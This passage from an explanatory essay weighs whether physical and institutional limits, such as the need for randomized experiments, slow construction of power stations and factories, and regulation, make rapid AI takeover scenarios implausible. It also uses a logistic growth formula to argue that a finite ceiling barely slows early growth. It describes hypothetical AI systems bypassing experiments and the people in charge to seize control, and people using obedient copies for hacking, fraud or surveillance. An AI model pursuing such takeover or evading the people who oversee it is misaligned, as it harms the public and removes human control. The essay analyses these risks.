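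Scientists need to test ideas against the world, as in the drug trials discussed earlier. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Embodied Bottleneck" in science. Raye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that more data may not help if all of it comes from observation. Hospital records might show that patients who take a drug recover more often, either because the drug works or because doctors give it to healthier patients. Reading the records faster wouldn't show which explanation is right if the records left out what the doctors knew. Someone would have to give the drug to patients chosen at random.

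Construction also slows the growth of AI itself. Power stations take two to ten years to build, according to 01.me, and a system that designed a better chip overnight would still have to wait for a factory to make it.

Human institutions add delays unrelated to physics. Banks check identities, laboratories control access to dangerous samples, and governments can require tests before a company releases a model. Genewein and colleagues expect that a serious accident could turn the public against AI and make its further growth politically impossible. They also expect economic and military rivalry to encourage continued growth, since a country that slows down may fear losing to one that doesn't.

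These obstacles make the fastest disaster scenarios less credible. To go from its first conversation to world domination in a weekend, a machine would have to bypass the experiments, the building work and the people in charge of both. But a slower threat can still be catastrophic. The delay gives people time to notice and respond, which helps only if they can recognise the threat and agree on what to do.

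### Which dangers fit within the limits?

Physical limits rule out an intelligence that grows to infinity and a machine with perfect foresight, so a threat model that depends on either one describes something that can't happen.

A finite ceiling may do little to slow growth below it. In the simplest S-shaped curve, a quantity x with ceiling C grows at the rate

r × (1 − x/C),

where r is the rate it would have without a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is a million times the present level. After a 10,000-fold increase, x is still only 1 per cent of C, and growth continues at 99 per cent of its original rate. Anyone who watched only the rate would hardly notice the ceiling before growth had transformed the world. Real growth may slow much earlier because of shortages of data, money or electricity, but in that case the shortages would deserve the credit.

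A dangerous system does not need perfect foresight, because it can correct its plans as it goes, as human criminals and armies do. Whether a large group of human-level systems succeeded would depend on its goals, its access to the physical world and the quality of the defences against it, and physical limits on storage and energy do not determine any of these.

The systems might not need harmful goals of their own to pose a catastrophic risk. A government or criminal group could use 100,000 obedient copies for hacking, fraud or surveillance. At 10 kilowatts each, the copies would need the output of one power station.
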